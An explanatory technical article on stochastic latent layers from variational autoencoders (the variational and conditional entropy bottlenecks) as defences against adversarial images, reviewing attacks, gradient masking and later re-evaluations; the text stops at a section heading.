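# Stochastic latent layers from variational autoencoders as a defence against adversarial images

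## How a layer from a variational autoencoder works inside a classifier, and how robustness is measured

A stochastic latent layer in a neural network computes the mean and variance of a distribution for each input, then passes a random sample from that distribution to the next layer. It comes from the variational autoencoder, a model for generating data, and since 2016 several groups have built it into image classifiers, partly for security. Ordinary classifiers fail on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly so that the network mislabels them, and classifiers with a stochastic latent layer often score better on these images. However, noise inside a network can also weaken the attacks that researchers use to measure robustness, so a good score may be due to a weakened attack rather than a sound defence.

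### Adversarial images

Training a neural network means computing the gradient of a loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusting the weights slightly to lower the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the image's pixels, and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. For example, an altered picture of a frog still looks like a frog to a person, but the classifier labels it "truck".

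A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and may change. Most of the work here uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The attacker may usually change each red, green and blue value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a limit written as 8/255. Papers call this an ℓ∞ limit because it applies to the largest change in any single value, regardless of how many values change. People sometimes notice changes of this kind. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025), volunteers asked to spot altered images almost always missed the weakest perturbations but caught stronger ones with some consistency.

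The attacker is normally "white-box", meaning they know the architecture and every weight. Against a random layer, they know the distribution but not the particular draw. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and limit. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound because a better attack can lower it, and only a mathematical proof can rule out such an attack.

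*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only a linear model to explain why shifting each value by eight steps out of 255 can fool a classifier. Suppose a unit sums n inputs with weights of average size m, and the attacker shifts every input by the limit r, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. The sum moves by r·m·n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at 8/255 the sum moves by about 96 times m, although each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically change the sum by less than 2 times m.

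Because of that cancellation, noise is likely to be a weak defence, and Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Networks trained with random noise on the pixels did about as badly, at 86.2% and 90.4% depending on the noise. Training on adversarial images reduced the error to 17.9%. A stochastic latent layer differs from the noise in that experiment because training determines how much noise each internal feature receives for each image.

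### What the classifier keeps of the autoencoder

Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the variational autoencoder in 2013. Its encoder turns an image into a mean and a variance for each of a small number of latent variables. The model draws a random value for each variable from the resulting distribution, and its decoder reconstructs the image from those values. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the distance between the encoder's distribution and a fixed prior, usually the standard normal distribution. The penalty keeps the latent values of all images clustered around the origin, so after training a user can draw new values from the prior and decode them into a new image.

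Most classifiers of this kind keep the variational autoencoder's encoder and random layer but replace the decoder with a classification head, often a single layer, which turns the sampled values into class probabilities. The encoder is then the part of the classifier before the random layer.

Sampling creates a problem for training, since "draw a random number" has no useful derivative. Reparameterisation gets round it. The layer computes

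z = μ + σε,

where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation and ε a draw from the standard normal distribution. All the randomness now sits in ε, which does not depend on the weights. For a given draw, z changes by one unit for each unit of μ and by ε units for each unit of σ, so gradients pass through to the encoder. They also pass all the way to the pixels. The step that makes the layer trainable leaves it open to gradient attacks too, though each gradient is only as good as the draw behind it.

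The loss becomes the usual cross-entropy for classification plus β times the KL divergence from the prior, with β setting the strength of the pull. For one latent variable and a standard normal prior the KL divergence is

KL = (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) / 2.

If μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, then σ² = 0.25 and ln σ² ≈ −1.386, so KL ≈ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) / 2 ≈ 0.82 nats. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. For several independent latent variables, the total KL is the sum of their individual values.

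The penalty reaches its minimum of zero only at μ = 0 and σ = 1, where the layer outputs pure noise and carries no information about the image. Shrinking σ to 0.01 while μ stays at 0 raises the penalty to about 4.1 nats, and moving μ to 3 while σ stays at 1 raises it to 4.5. Noise makes classification harder, so without the penalty, training would tend to make the noise negligible in one of these two ways. The penalty forces a trade-off between separating the classes and staying close to pure noise, which proponents expect to produce a smoother decision boundary.

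### Prediction from a random layer

Once trained, the same network can predict in several ways, and papers do not always make clear which one was tested. It can set ε to zero and classify from the mean, which makes the network deterministic. It can also classify from one random sample, or draw many samples and either average their class probabilities or choose the class that ranks first most often. The encoder runs only once in every case, so each extra sample requires only another pass through the head.

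Predicting from the mean, from one sample or by a vote over many samples can give very different accuracy. In a toy case, there is one latent variable with σ = 0.5, and the head chooses class A whenever z is above zero. A clean image of class A has μ = 1, and a single sample falls on the wrong side about 2.3% of the time. If an attacker pushes the mean to −0.1, prediction from the mean is always wrong and a vote over many samples is nearly always wrong, but prediction from one sample is still right 42% of the time. The network is no more robust in this last case, because the attack has moved the mean only just past the boundary and sampling noise sometimes puts z back on the correct side. The same noise also makes a single sample wrong 42% of the time for a class A image whose mean is +0.1.

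Averaging the class probabilities across samples can give a different prediction from a majority vote. Suppose three samples give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, and "dog" is the only other class. The average probability of cat is 0.6, so averaging predicts cat, but a majority vote predicts dog by two to one. Averaging the outputs also does not generally give the same result as classifying from the mean latent vector, because the classifier head is not linear.

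### The standard attacks

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), comes from the same 2014 paper as the linear argument. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. This takes little computation, but it relies on the loss being roughly linear across the allowed range.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead, clipping the image back into the allowed range after each one: x ← Proj(x + α · sign(gradient)), where α is the step size. Evaluators start it at a random point in the range and often restart it several times, counting an image as robust only if every run fails. With a randomised classifier, restarts widen the search but also give the attacker more chances to succeed through a lucky random draw, so careful evaluators recheck the final image on fresh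 draws.

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change to an image that causes an error. It maximises a loss minus λ times the size of the change, and finds a good λ by binary search. An evaluator can then check whether the change falls within the limit.

None of these was built with a random network in mind. Expectation over transformation (EOT) adapts them. As Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write it out, the attacker wants the gradient of the classifier's average output, and estimates it by drawing the internal noise n times and averaging the n gradients:

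gradient ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f(x; εᵢ).

The attacker feeds this average to PGD or any other gradient attack, though a finite n leaves some noise in the estimate. How much EOT matters depends on the defence. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes ensembles that pick a member network at random for each query. Plain PGD easily broke an ensemble whose members shared an architecture, but could fail against a more diverse one. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) re-tested a classifier that draws noise at prediction time in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, and its robust accuracy dropped substantially under EOT.

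Some attacks use no gradients. Square, the best known, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if the classifier's scores get worse. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so a defence cannot stop it by damaging gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial image on a different network and tries it on the target.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with no settings to tune: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, FAB, which minimises the change to the image, and Square. It has become the common test because researchers often evaluated their own defences with attacks that were too weak. According to *RobustBench*, the paper behind the main public leaderboard, a large study found that AutoAttack gave lower robustness figures than the original publications in almost every case. In a small demonstration on 50 test images included with the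 leaderboard's software, one defended network has 58% accuracy under plain PGD and 52% under two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

Even AutoAttack follows a fixed procedure, whereas researchers design an adaptive attack to target the weaknesses of a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, mostly with simpler attacks than those in the original papers, although nearly all of those papers had included some adaptive evaluation.

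### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the defence that has lasted. At each training step, it attacks the current network and then trains on the resulting images. Formally, the weights minimise the loss at the worst point within the limit around each training image. Nobody can find that point exactly, so PGD approximates it, typically with ten steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

TRADES (2019) adds a second term to the ordinary loss on the clean image: the KL divergence between the network's class probabilities on the clean image and on its perturbed copy. A coefficient on this term controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. This KL term does not involve a prior. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), published a year later, also perturbs the network's weights before each update, in a direction that increases the loss. This steers training towards weights where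 small changes do little damage. AWP can be added to either plain adversarial training or TRADES.

Several of the stochastic designs combine the random layer with adversarial training, and such combinations deserve suspicion. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training cannot find adversarial images, perhaps because the defence obstructs it, the network never learns to resist them.

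### Gradient masking

This obstruction is called gradient masking. The network's gradients no longer help an attacker find adversarial images, though such images still exist. *REGroup* (2020) lists three causes: gradients can shrink towards zero, a non-differentiable step can destroy them, or noise can scramble them. A stochastic latent layer is an obvious candidate for the third because it adds noise. Gradient masking can be unintentional, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for treating it as a matter of degree.

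Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner made the problem of masked gradients famous in 2018, when they examined defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. According to *MUTEN* (2021), seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in a defence that combines a network's internal layers over several noisy copies of the image. Its randomness and its way of combining layers masked the gradients severely, and adaptive attacks cut its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

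One symptom evaluators watch for is accuracy that keeps falling as the attack gets more restarts, which suggests that single runs are getting stuck. Another is a query-only attack that beats the gradient attacks, since an attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one without. The RobustBench leaderboard includes a network with both symptoms, whose activation function discards all but the largest values. Its accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and fell to 7.40% after one more run of gradient attack with thirty restarts of Square.

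Successful attacks with transferred images are evidence of the same thing. Another leaderboard entry, which adds a block based on differential equations to an adversarially trained network, scored 71.28%. Adversarial images made on the underlying network, without the block, lowered the score to 64.20%, below that network's own 66.56%.

Another test is to run the attack with a very large limit. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. No classifier can beat chance on identical images, and chance is 10% for ten equally common classes. If accuracy stays above 10%, the attack is failing to find adversarial images that certainly exist. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the image entirely, so accuracy should be zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on paper-ballot voting, reports a gradient attack that left accuracy at 16% at that limit.

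Passing all these checks does not clear a defence, but failing one is a good reason to distrust its headline number.

### The best results in late 2026

As of late 2026, the top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues built it in 2024 by adversarially training a very large network on 300 million synthetic images. The table compares it with older results. The numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and width.

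| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| PGD adversarial training (2018) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (2019) | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| AWP (2020) | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| Best leaderboard entry (2024) | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Two papers report higher figures. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. Its network, which the leaderboard does not list, also relies on adversarial training with synthetic images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports 75.28% after flattening small variations in the features of Bartoldson's network, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives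 this as the record. But Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their method masks gradients, and an attack that replaces the flattening step with a smooth function when computing gradients cuts the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network they started from. A fair benchmark is therefore about 74 to 75%. The rows for TRADES and AWP are a better comparison for the designs of 2016 to 2021, which mostly had small networks and no synthetic data.

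Robustness still lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel matched each of 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard at this limit with an ordinary network of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust networks' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower.

The *RobustBench* leaderboard accepts only classifiers whose forward pass is fully deterministic, which excludes those that sample at prediction time. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set this rule because, they argue, randomness often makes gradient attacks harder without adding much real robustness. A classifier with a stochastic latent layer could qualify if it predicted from the mean of the latent distribution. If it predicts from samples, the evidence for its robustness comes from whatever attacks its developers or their critics chose to run.

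## The deep variational information bottleneck (2016)

In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), Alemi, Fischer and two other Google researchers added a stochastic latent layer to an image classifier. They derived the training loss from information theory, and it has the same form as the loss of a variational autoencoder. They called the method VIB, for variational information bottleneck. They used no adversarial images in training, and reported fewer errors on clean images and much better resistance to two kinds of attack.

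### From information to a training loss

Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a definition of a good internal representation. If X is an image, Y its label and Z the network's code for the image, then Z should reveal as much as possible about Y and otherwise as little as possible about X. Mutual information measures both. I(Z,Y) is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning the code, and I(Z,X) is the same quantity for the image. The aim is to maximise

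I(Z,Y) − β I(Z,X).

Without the second term, a network could copy the image into Z, because a perfect copy contains all the information the image has about the label.

A deep network working with real images cannot compute either term, because both involve averages over the unknown distribution of images. Alemi and colleagues replaced each term with a bound that the network can compute.

The first term equals H(Y) + E[log p(y|z)], where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the code, E is an average over images and noise, and p(y|z) is the true probability of the label given the code. Nobody knows p(y|z), but the classifier's head outputs an estimate of it, q(y|z). The KL divergence between the true distribution and any estimate is never negative, so the estimate cannot have a higher average log probability than the truth:

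I(Z,Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|z)].

H(Y) depends only on the data. Raising this lower bound therefore means lowering −log q(y|z), which is the usual cross-entropy.

The second term equals E[log p(z|x) − log p(z)]. The encoder supplies p(z|x), the distribution of codes for one image. The trouble is p(z), the distribution of codes pooled over all images. Alemi and colleagues substituted a fixed prior r(z), the standard normal distribution. By the same argument, this can only make the quantity larger:

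I(Z,X) ≤ E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))].

Putting the two bounds together and changing the sign gives a loss to minimise, averaged over the training images:

J = −log q(y | μ + σε) + β · KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)).

The derivation produces the usual loss for a stochastic latent layer and shows that the average KL divergence in its penalty is an upper limit on how much information about the image gets through the layer. The true amount is lower by the KL divergence between the distribution of codes pooled over all images and the prior, so the figures Alemi and colleagues gave in bits are also upper limits.

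### What β controls

β is the price of information. When σ is already small, halving it for one latent variable adds about 0.69 nats to the KL divergence. At β = 0.1 this adds 0.069 to the loss, and at β = 0.001 it adds only 0.0007, so a very slight improvement in classification is enough to pay for it. As β falls towards zero, training therefore shrinks σ towards zero as well, and the network becomes nearly deterministic.

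At the other extreme, the layer passes on too little information to tell the classes apart. Distinguishing ten equally common classes takes log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.3. Alemi and colleagues trained networks across a wide range of β on MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale. The error rate rose sharply once β exceeded roughly 0.01, where the information fell below 3.3 bits. The networks did best with β between 0.001 and 0.01, when the layer passed on roughly 10 to 100 bits. With β below 0.001, they overfitted, doing better on the training images than on the test images.

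Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, explained why the collapse is abrupt. The code depends on the label only through the image, so it can never hold more information about the label than about the image: I(Z,Y) ≤ I(Z,X). If β is 1 or more, the objective I(Z,Y) − β I(Z,X) can then never rise above zero. A code that ignores the image scores exactly zero, so it is already optimal. Label noise lowers the threshold. When they trained VIB to separate the digits 0 and 1 with 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for every β above about 0.31, then rose sharply just below that value. (They put the coefficient on the other term, so their own figure is the inverse, 3.25.)

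The 2016 MNIST networks collapsed at a β of about 0.01, well below 1. This early collapse could have occurred because the theorem concerns exact mutual information, whereas VIB penalises an upper bound on it, or because gradient descent can settle into a collapsed solution even when a better one exists. With more classes, information can be lost in stages. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) trained VIB on CIFAR-10 at many values of β and found several separate transitions, each corresponding to one more component of the relationship between images and labels.

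To see what the codes look like, Alemi and colleagues also trained a version with only two latent variables and drew each test image's distribution as an ellipse. As β increased, the ellipses grew relative to the distances between them. At β = 0.1, an image's ellipse overlapped heavily with those of other images of the same digit, but different digits remained separate enough for good predictions. At still higher values of β, all the ellipses merged.

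### The argument for robustness

The argument for robustness rests on that middle regime. Alemi and colleagues reasoned that because the encoder maps each image to a distribution instead of a single point, small, idiosyncratic changes to the image are less likely to get through the layer. If a code records only that an image is some sort of 7, the details of this particular 7, including any that an attacker has added, ought to be lost in the noise.

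Suppose an attack shifts the mean of one latent variable by 0.1 and leaves σ unchanged. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is the squared shift divided by 2σ². With σ = 0.01 this is 50 nats, so the two distributions hardly overlap and the head can easily react to the difference. With σ = 1 the divergence is only 0.005 nats, so a single sample provides almost no evidence of whether the attack took place.

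The defence assumes that a small change in the pixels shifts the mean only slightly, but the loss does not guarantee this. The KL penalty limits how much information the codes carry, on average, about the training images, while an attacker chooses images outside the training set. If a barely visible pattern moves the mean by three units instead of 0.1, noise with σ = 1 will not hide the shift. Only experiments can show whether such patterns exist for a given encoder.

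### Handwritten digits

The main MNIST network had an encoder with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and a stochastic layer of 256 latent variables. The head was a single linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Alemi and colleagues kept the head simple to show the effect of the stochastic layer.

At β = 0.001, this network misclassified 1.13% of clean test images, against 1.38% for a deterministic network without regularisation and 1.34% for one with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The improvement over the unregularised network is 25 images in 10,000. The strongest alternative cited in the paper was a penalty on overconfident predictions, which had a published error of 1.17% but reached only 1.36% in the paper's own runs. VIB was at least no worse than ordinary regularisers on clean images, and the paper did not claim more than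 that.

"Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" averaged the class probabilities over 12 samples of the code for its attacks. This amounts to a small-scale version of EOT, and it was careful practice for 2016.

They ran three tests:

- In the first, the Carlini-Wagner attack tried to turn ten images of the digit 0 into images that the network would label 1. They chose this pair because zeros and ones look least alike to people. The deterministic networks gave way to small changes. Against VIB with a fairly large β, the attack often found nothing before it ran out of iterations, and where it succeeded it needed larger changes, concentrated in fewer pixels.
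- The second used the single-step FGSM attack on the first 1,000 test images. The plain deterministic network kept only about 1% to 5% of its predictions right, depending on the size of the perturbation, and the dropout network about 5% to 16%. VIB did better than both, and its advantage grew with β.
- The third was the Carlini-Wagner attack on the same 1,000 images, both with a randomly chosen target label and with any wrong label counting as success. Both deterministic networks scored 0%. VIB scored significantly higher over a broad range of β.

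All the networks classified more than 98.4% of clean images correctly, so differences in clean accuracy cannot explain these gaps.

The single-step results are hard to interpret because Alemi and colleagues plotted them as multiples of the baseline's accuracy. When the baseline scores 1%, a tenfold improvement brings accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten digits.

A deeper problem with the third test is that Alemi and colleagues set no upper limit on the size of the change. A network that reads 98.4% of digits correctly will change its answer if the attacker redraws a 3 as an 8, so a successful attack exists for practically every image. Any accuracy above zero therefore means that the attack on VIB failed to find some of these changes. This could be because the nearest adversarial images were far away or because the gradients did not lead towards them. The perturbation sizes in the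 first test are more informative, but they come from only ten images of a single digit.

### ImageNet

The second set of experiments used ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Alemi and colleagues took a published, pretrained network, Inception-ResNet-v2, which classified 80.4% of the validation images correctly. They ran every image through it up to the layer before the output, which gave 1,536 numbers per image. They then trained a small network on these numbers, with two ordinary layers, a stochastic layer of 1,024 latent variables and a linear head. The matched deterministic network had an ordinary layer in place of the stochastic one.

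| Network | Clean accuracy | Attacks that reached the target | Average L2 change | Average largest change to one value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Inception-ResNet-v2 | 80.4% | 30 of 30 | 14.43 | 0.44 |
| Matched deterministic network | 78.75% | 30 of 30 | 6.45 | 0.18 |
| VIB, β = 0.01 | 80.12% | 17 of 30 | 43.27 | 0.92 |

The stochastic layer barely reduced accuracy on clean images. It passed on about 45 bits per image, compared with over 10,000 at β = 0, where accuracy was 78.87%. Telling 1,000 classes apart takes about 10 bits, so the penalty had removed most of the information the classifier did not need.

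The researchers attacked each network using the roughly 30 of the first 40 validation images that it classified correctly. They used the Carlini-Wagner method to try to make the network answer "soccer ball". The attack always worked on the deterministic networks, but on VIB it reached the target 17 times and failed 13 times. The changes to the images were also much larger for VIB, as measured by L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared changes to all values). A person could see the changes in many of the images altered to fool VIB, whereas those for the other two networks were hardly noticeable.

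Yet all 30 attacks on VIB changed the predicted class. In the 13 that missed their target, the network predicted neither the correct label nor "soccer ball". Robust accuracy was therefore zero on this sample. Alemi and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote, describing the result as "partial" robustness, meaning that an attacker has more difficulty choosing the error but can still cause one.

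The size of VIB's advantage also depends on the baseline. Fooling VIB took changes 6.7 times as large as fooling the matched network, but only three times as large as fooling the original Inception-ResNet-v2. Adding two ordinary layers and a deterministic bottleneck had made the original network easier to attack, so part of VIB's advantage over the matched network offsets that loss. Each measured distance is also only the size of the smallest change the attack found. A poor search returns larger changes too, so a larger distance could come from a sturdier classifier or from gradients that mislead the attack.

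### Two results that do not fit the explanation

If noise in the code blocks small perturbations, then removing the noise should let them through. Alemi and colleagues tested this on MNIST by setting every σ to zero at test time, so that the head classified from the mean. The results did not change noticeably.

Whatever hindered the attacks was therefore already present in the trained weights. Training with noise may have made the encoder place the classes further apart, or made the head less sensitive to small shifts, and these benefits would remain without the noise. This explanation is reasonable, but it differs from the original one, in which each image's distribution absorbs the change. The result also counts against the idea that sampling noise misled the attacker in these tests, although a deterministic network can have unhelpful gradients too, for instance when its loss is nearly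 flat around most images. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiments in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. In their tests the two modes did give different results, and PGD with enough random restarts reduced VIB's accuracy on MNIST to zero.

The other awkward result was at the opposite end of the β scale, where VIB kept a surprising amount of accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack even with β at 10⁻¹¹. That value was indistinguishable from zero and leaves practically no penalty, no compression and very little noise, yet the explicitly deterministic network scored 0%.

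Alemi and colleagues' explanation was that averaging a softmax over normally distributed codes makes the classifier approximately quadratic, and a quadratic classifier can in principle be more robust than a linear one. The theory comes from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which illustrates it with tiny images containing either a vertical or a horizontal line. The images with vertical lines are also very slightly brighter overall. A linear classifier cannot detect the direction of a line, but it can classify every image correctly by adding up the pixels to measure brightness. An L2 change of 0.1 is then enough to fool it. A quadratic classifier can detect the direction by multiplying neighbouring pixels, and on four-pixel images fooling it takes a change of about 0.71.

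The explanation has trouble at exactly the point where Alemi and colleagues needed it. Write s for the class probabilities computed from the mean code, W for the head's weights and Σ for the covariance of the noise. Their approximation for the log probability of class c is

log s_c − ½ tr(WΣWᵀ [diag(s) − s sᵀ]),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The second term is the correction that averaging over noise introduces, and it is proportional to σ². As β goes to zero, σ does too, so the correction vanishes. What remains is a plain softmax on the mean, which is the form of the deterministic network that scored 0%. Fawzi and colleagues also proved upper limits: a quadratic classifier may be robust, but nothing ensures that training will find a robust one. And their classifiers were quadratic in the pixels, while VIB's head is at best quadratic in a code that a deep encoder has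 already computed.

Since neither compression nor noise explains the apparent robustness, it is more plausible that the attack itself failed. The 2016 experiments did not include the checks that could have confirmed this, such as multiple restarts or images transferred from another network.

### Later tests of the same design

The VIB appeared much less robust against attacks with more steps. In *Learning Robust Variational Information Bottleneck with Reference*, Qian, Chen and Huang (2021) trained a convolutional VIB on MNIST with 256 latent variables and β = 0.001, and compared it with an ordinary convolutional network under FGSM and 40-step PGD.

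| Perturbation limit | Ordinary, FGSM | VIB, FGSM | Ordinary, PGD | VIB, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.64% | 97.24% | 92.60% | 92.06% |
| 0.10 | 91.03% | 96.52% | 87.36% | 43.28% |
| 0.15 | 89.76% | 95.52% | 64.54% | 2.55% |
| 0.20 | 88.73% | 94.20% | 22.88% | 0.03% |
| 0.30 | 86.57% | 88.44% | 0.36% | 0.00% |

At a limit of 0.20, VIB's accuracy was 94% against FGSM, which takes one large step, and almost zero against PGD, which took 40 small ones. The ordinary network's accuracy under FGSM is oddly high for a network without a defence, so its accuracy under PGD may be too high as well, and the table does not prove that VIB is the weaker of the two.

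Qian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are less useful because their attack was too weak to rank the two networks. At a perturbation limit of 0.03, close to 8/255, VIB scored 48.99% under PGD and the ordinary network scored 46.42%. A strong attack at that limit reduces ordinary networks to about 0%.

Papers on this family of methods have nevertheless continued to use single-step tests. *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025) compared VIB and its relatives on MNIST by their accuracy under a one-step attack. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) introduced a method for learning from mislabelled data, described it as inheriting VIB's robustness in theory, and also tested it on adversarial images.

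If compression were the source of robustness, changing the amount of information in the code should change robust accuracy. Maggipinto, Terzi and Susto (2020), in *β-Variational Classifiers Under Attack*, tested this with a related model. A β-variational classifier keeps the autoencoder's decoder and adds a classification head, so the same code of 100 latent variables is used both to reconstruct the image and to label it. Its penalty is β·|KL − C|, where C is a target for the KL divergence. Maggipinto et al. described β as usually very high, around 1,000, which forces the KL divergence towards C. They therefore varied C, which they called the capacity. C controls compression here, as β does in VIB, and a low C means strong compression.

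They attacked these models with 40-step PGD on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, and found no particular relation between capacity and robust accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, C = 0.01 and C = 1 did somewhat better against weak attacks, but C = 0.01 also had low accuracy on clean images. At the best capacity for each dataset, they then added a penalty that pushes the classifier to use fewer latent variables, hoping it would drop the ones an attacker could exploit. This did not help either. The most accurate of these MNIST models had an accuracy of 94% on clean images, 13.6% at a perturbation limit of 0.075 and 4.7% at 0.3. Its Fashion-MNIST counterpart fell from 76.4% on clean images to 21.6% at a limit of only 0.025.

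Unlike VIB, these models must reconstruct the image, so the code has to keep details that a pure classifier could discard. The result is therefore indirect evidence about VIB. But the decoder also showed what an attack does to the code. When Maggipinto and colleagues altered a 0 so that the head labelled it 6, the decoder produced something like a 6. The small change to the pixels had passed through the stochastic layer and moved the code into the region of another digit.

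## The conditional entropy bottleneck and the 2021 re-evaluation

Fischer and Alemi, two of the four researchers behind VIB, later published a successor, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB), with much stronger reported results. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reported that many of their CIFAR-10 networks withstood PGD better than a well-known adversarially trained network, although they were trained without adversarial images and lost no clean accuracy. A year later, Alemi and other researchers tested networks of this kind with much stronger attacks, and most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

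### A centre for each class

VIB pulls the codes of all images towards one prior, but the classification head can only distinguish classes whose codes lie apart. CEB reduces this conflict by giving each class its own normal distribution, whose centre the network learns during training. The penalty pulls each image's code towards the centre of its own class.

The idea comes from splitting the information that the code Z carries about the image X:

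I(Z,X) = I(Z,Y) + I(Z,X|Y).

I(Z,Y) is the information about the label Y. I(Z,X|Y) is everything else the code retains, such as the pose of a horse or the colour of a car. VIB penalises the whole sum, including the part the classifier needs. CEB penalises only the residual part, and maximises

I(Z,Y) − e^(−ρ) I(Z,X|Y).

As in VIB, the loss that Fischer and Alemi minimised comes from bounds on these quantities:

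J = −log q(y|z) + e^(−ρ) · KL(p(z|x) ‖ q(z|y)).

The conditional entropy bottleneck loss replaces the VIB loss's fixed prior with q(z|y), the distribution for class y, and otherwise differs only in how the coefficient is written.

They also simplified the layer. Their encoder predicts only a mean f(x), and the noise always has variance 1, so z = f(x) + ε. The class distributions have variance 1 as well, with learned centres μ_y. The KL divergence then reduces to half the squared distance between the image's mean and its class centre:

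KL = ‖f(x) − μ_y‖² / 2.

Suppose there is one latent variable, the class centre is at 3 and an image has mean 3.2. With the same unit noise, VIB's penalty for the distance from the origin is 3.2²/2 = 5.12 nats, while CEB's penalty for the distance from the class centre is 0.2²/2 = 0.02 nats.

ρ sets the strength of the bottleneck and runs in the opposite direction to β, so a lower ρ means stronger compression. The coefficient e^(−ρ) is 1 at ρ = 0, about 0.37 at ρ = 1 and about 0.007 at ρ = 5. If networks could optimise the exact information quantities, CEB would be equivalent to the original bottleneck with β = 1/(1 + e^ρ). The range from ρ = 1 to ρ = 5 would then correspond to β from about 0.27 down to 0.007.

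Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, argued that an ideal code holds exactly the information needed for the label, which is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, for ten equally common classes. Fischer also argued that a sufficiently powerful network should reach this point at ρ = 0, and networks trained on Fashion-MNIST did. Fischer hypothesised that such a code would improve robustness because it should weight each feature of the image by how well it predicts the label, so an attacker would have to change a weakly predictive feature a great deal to exploit it. Fischer tested this hypothesis by experiment but did not try to prove it.

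Since the two objectives are equivalent in theory, any practical advantage of CEB must come from the bounds or from differences in training. Fischer and Alemi described CEB's bound as the tighter of the two, but Geiger and Fischer (2020) showed that neither bound is tighter in every case. CEB's bound is plausibly tighter when the codes form ten separate clusters, which a single normal distribution fits badly.

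At test time, Fischer and Alemi switched the noise off and classified from f(x). A trained CEB network is therefore deterministic, so random draws cannot scramble an attacker's gradients. It could still mask gradients in other ways. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes defences whose design breaks the gradients from networks that learn to break gradient descent during training. CEB could mask gradients only in the second way.

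The learned centres also weaken the argument that noise hides small perturbations, because the CEB penalty doesn't limit how far apart the centres are. If two classes are centred at −10 and +10 on one latent variable, and every image is encoded exactly at its class's centre, the VIB penalty with unit noise is 50 nats per image, while the CEB penalty is zero. Noise of size 1 is then irrelevant to the classification. The code carries only one bit, the label, so in information terms the compression is perfect. But, as with VIB, nothing in the loss stops a small change in the pixels from moving an image from one cluster to the other.

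### The results of 2020

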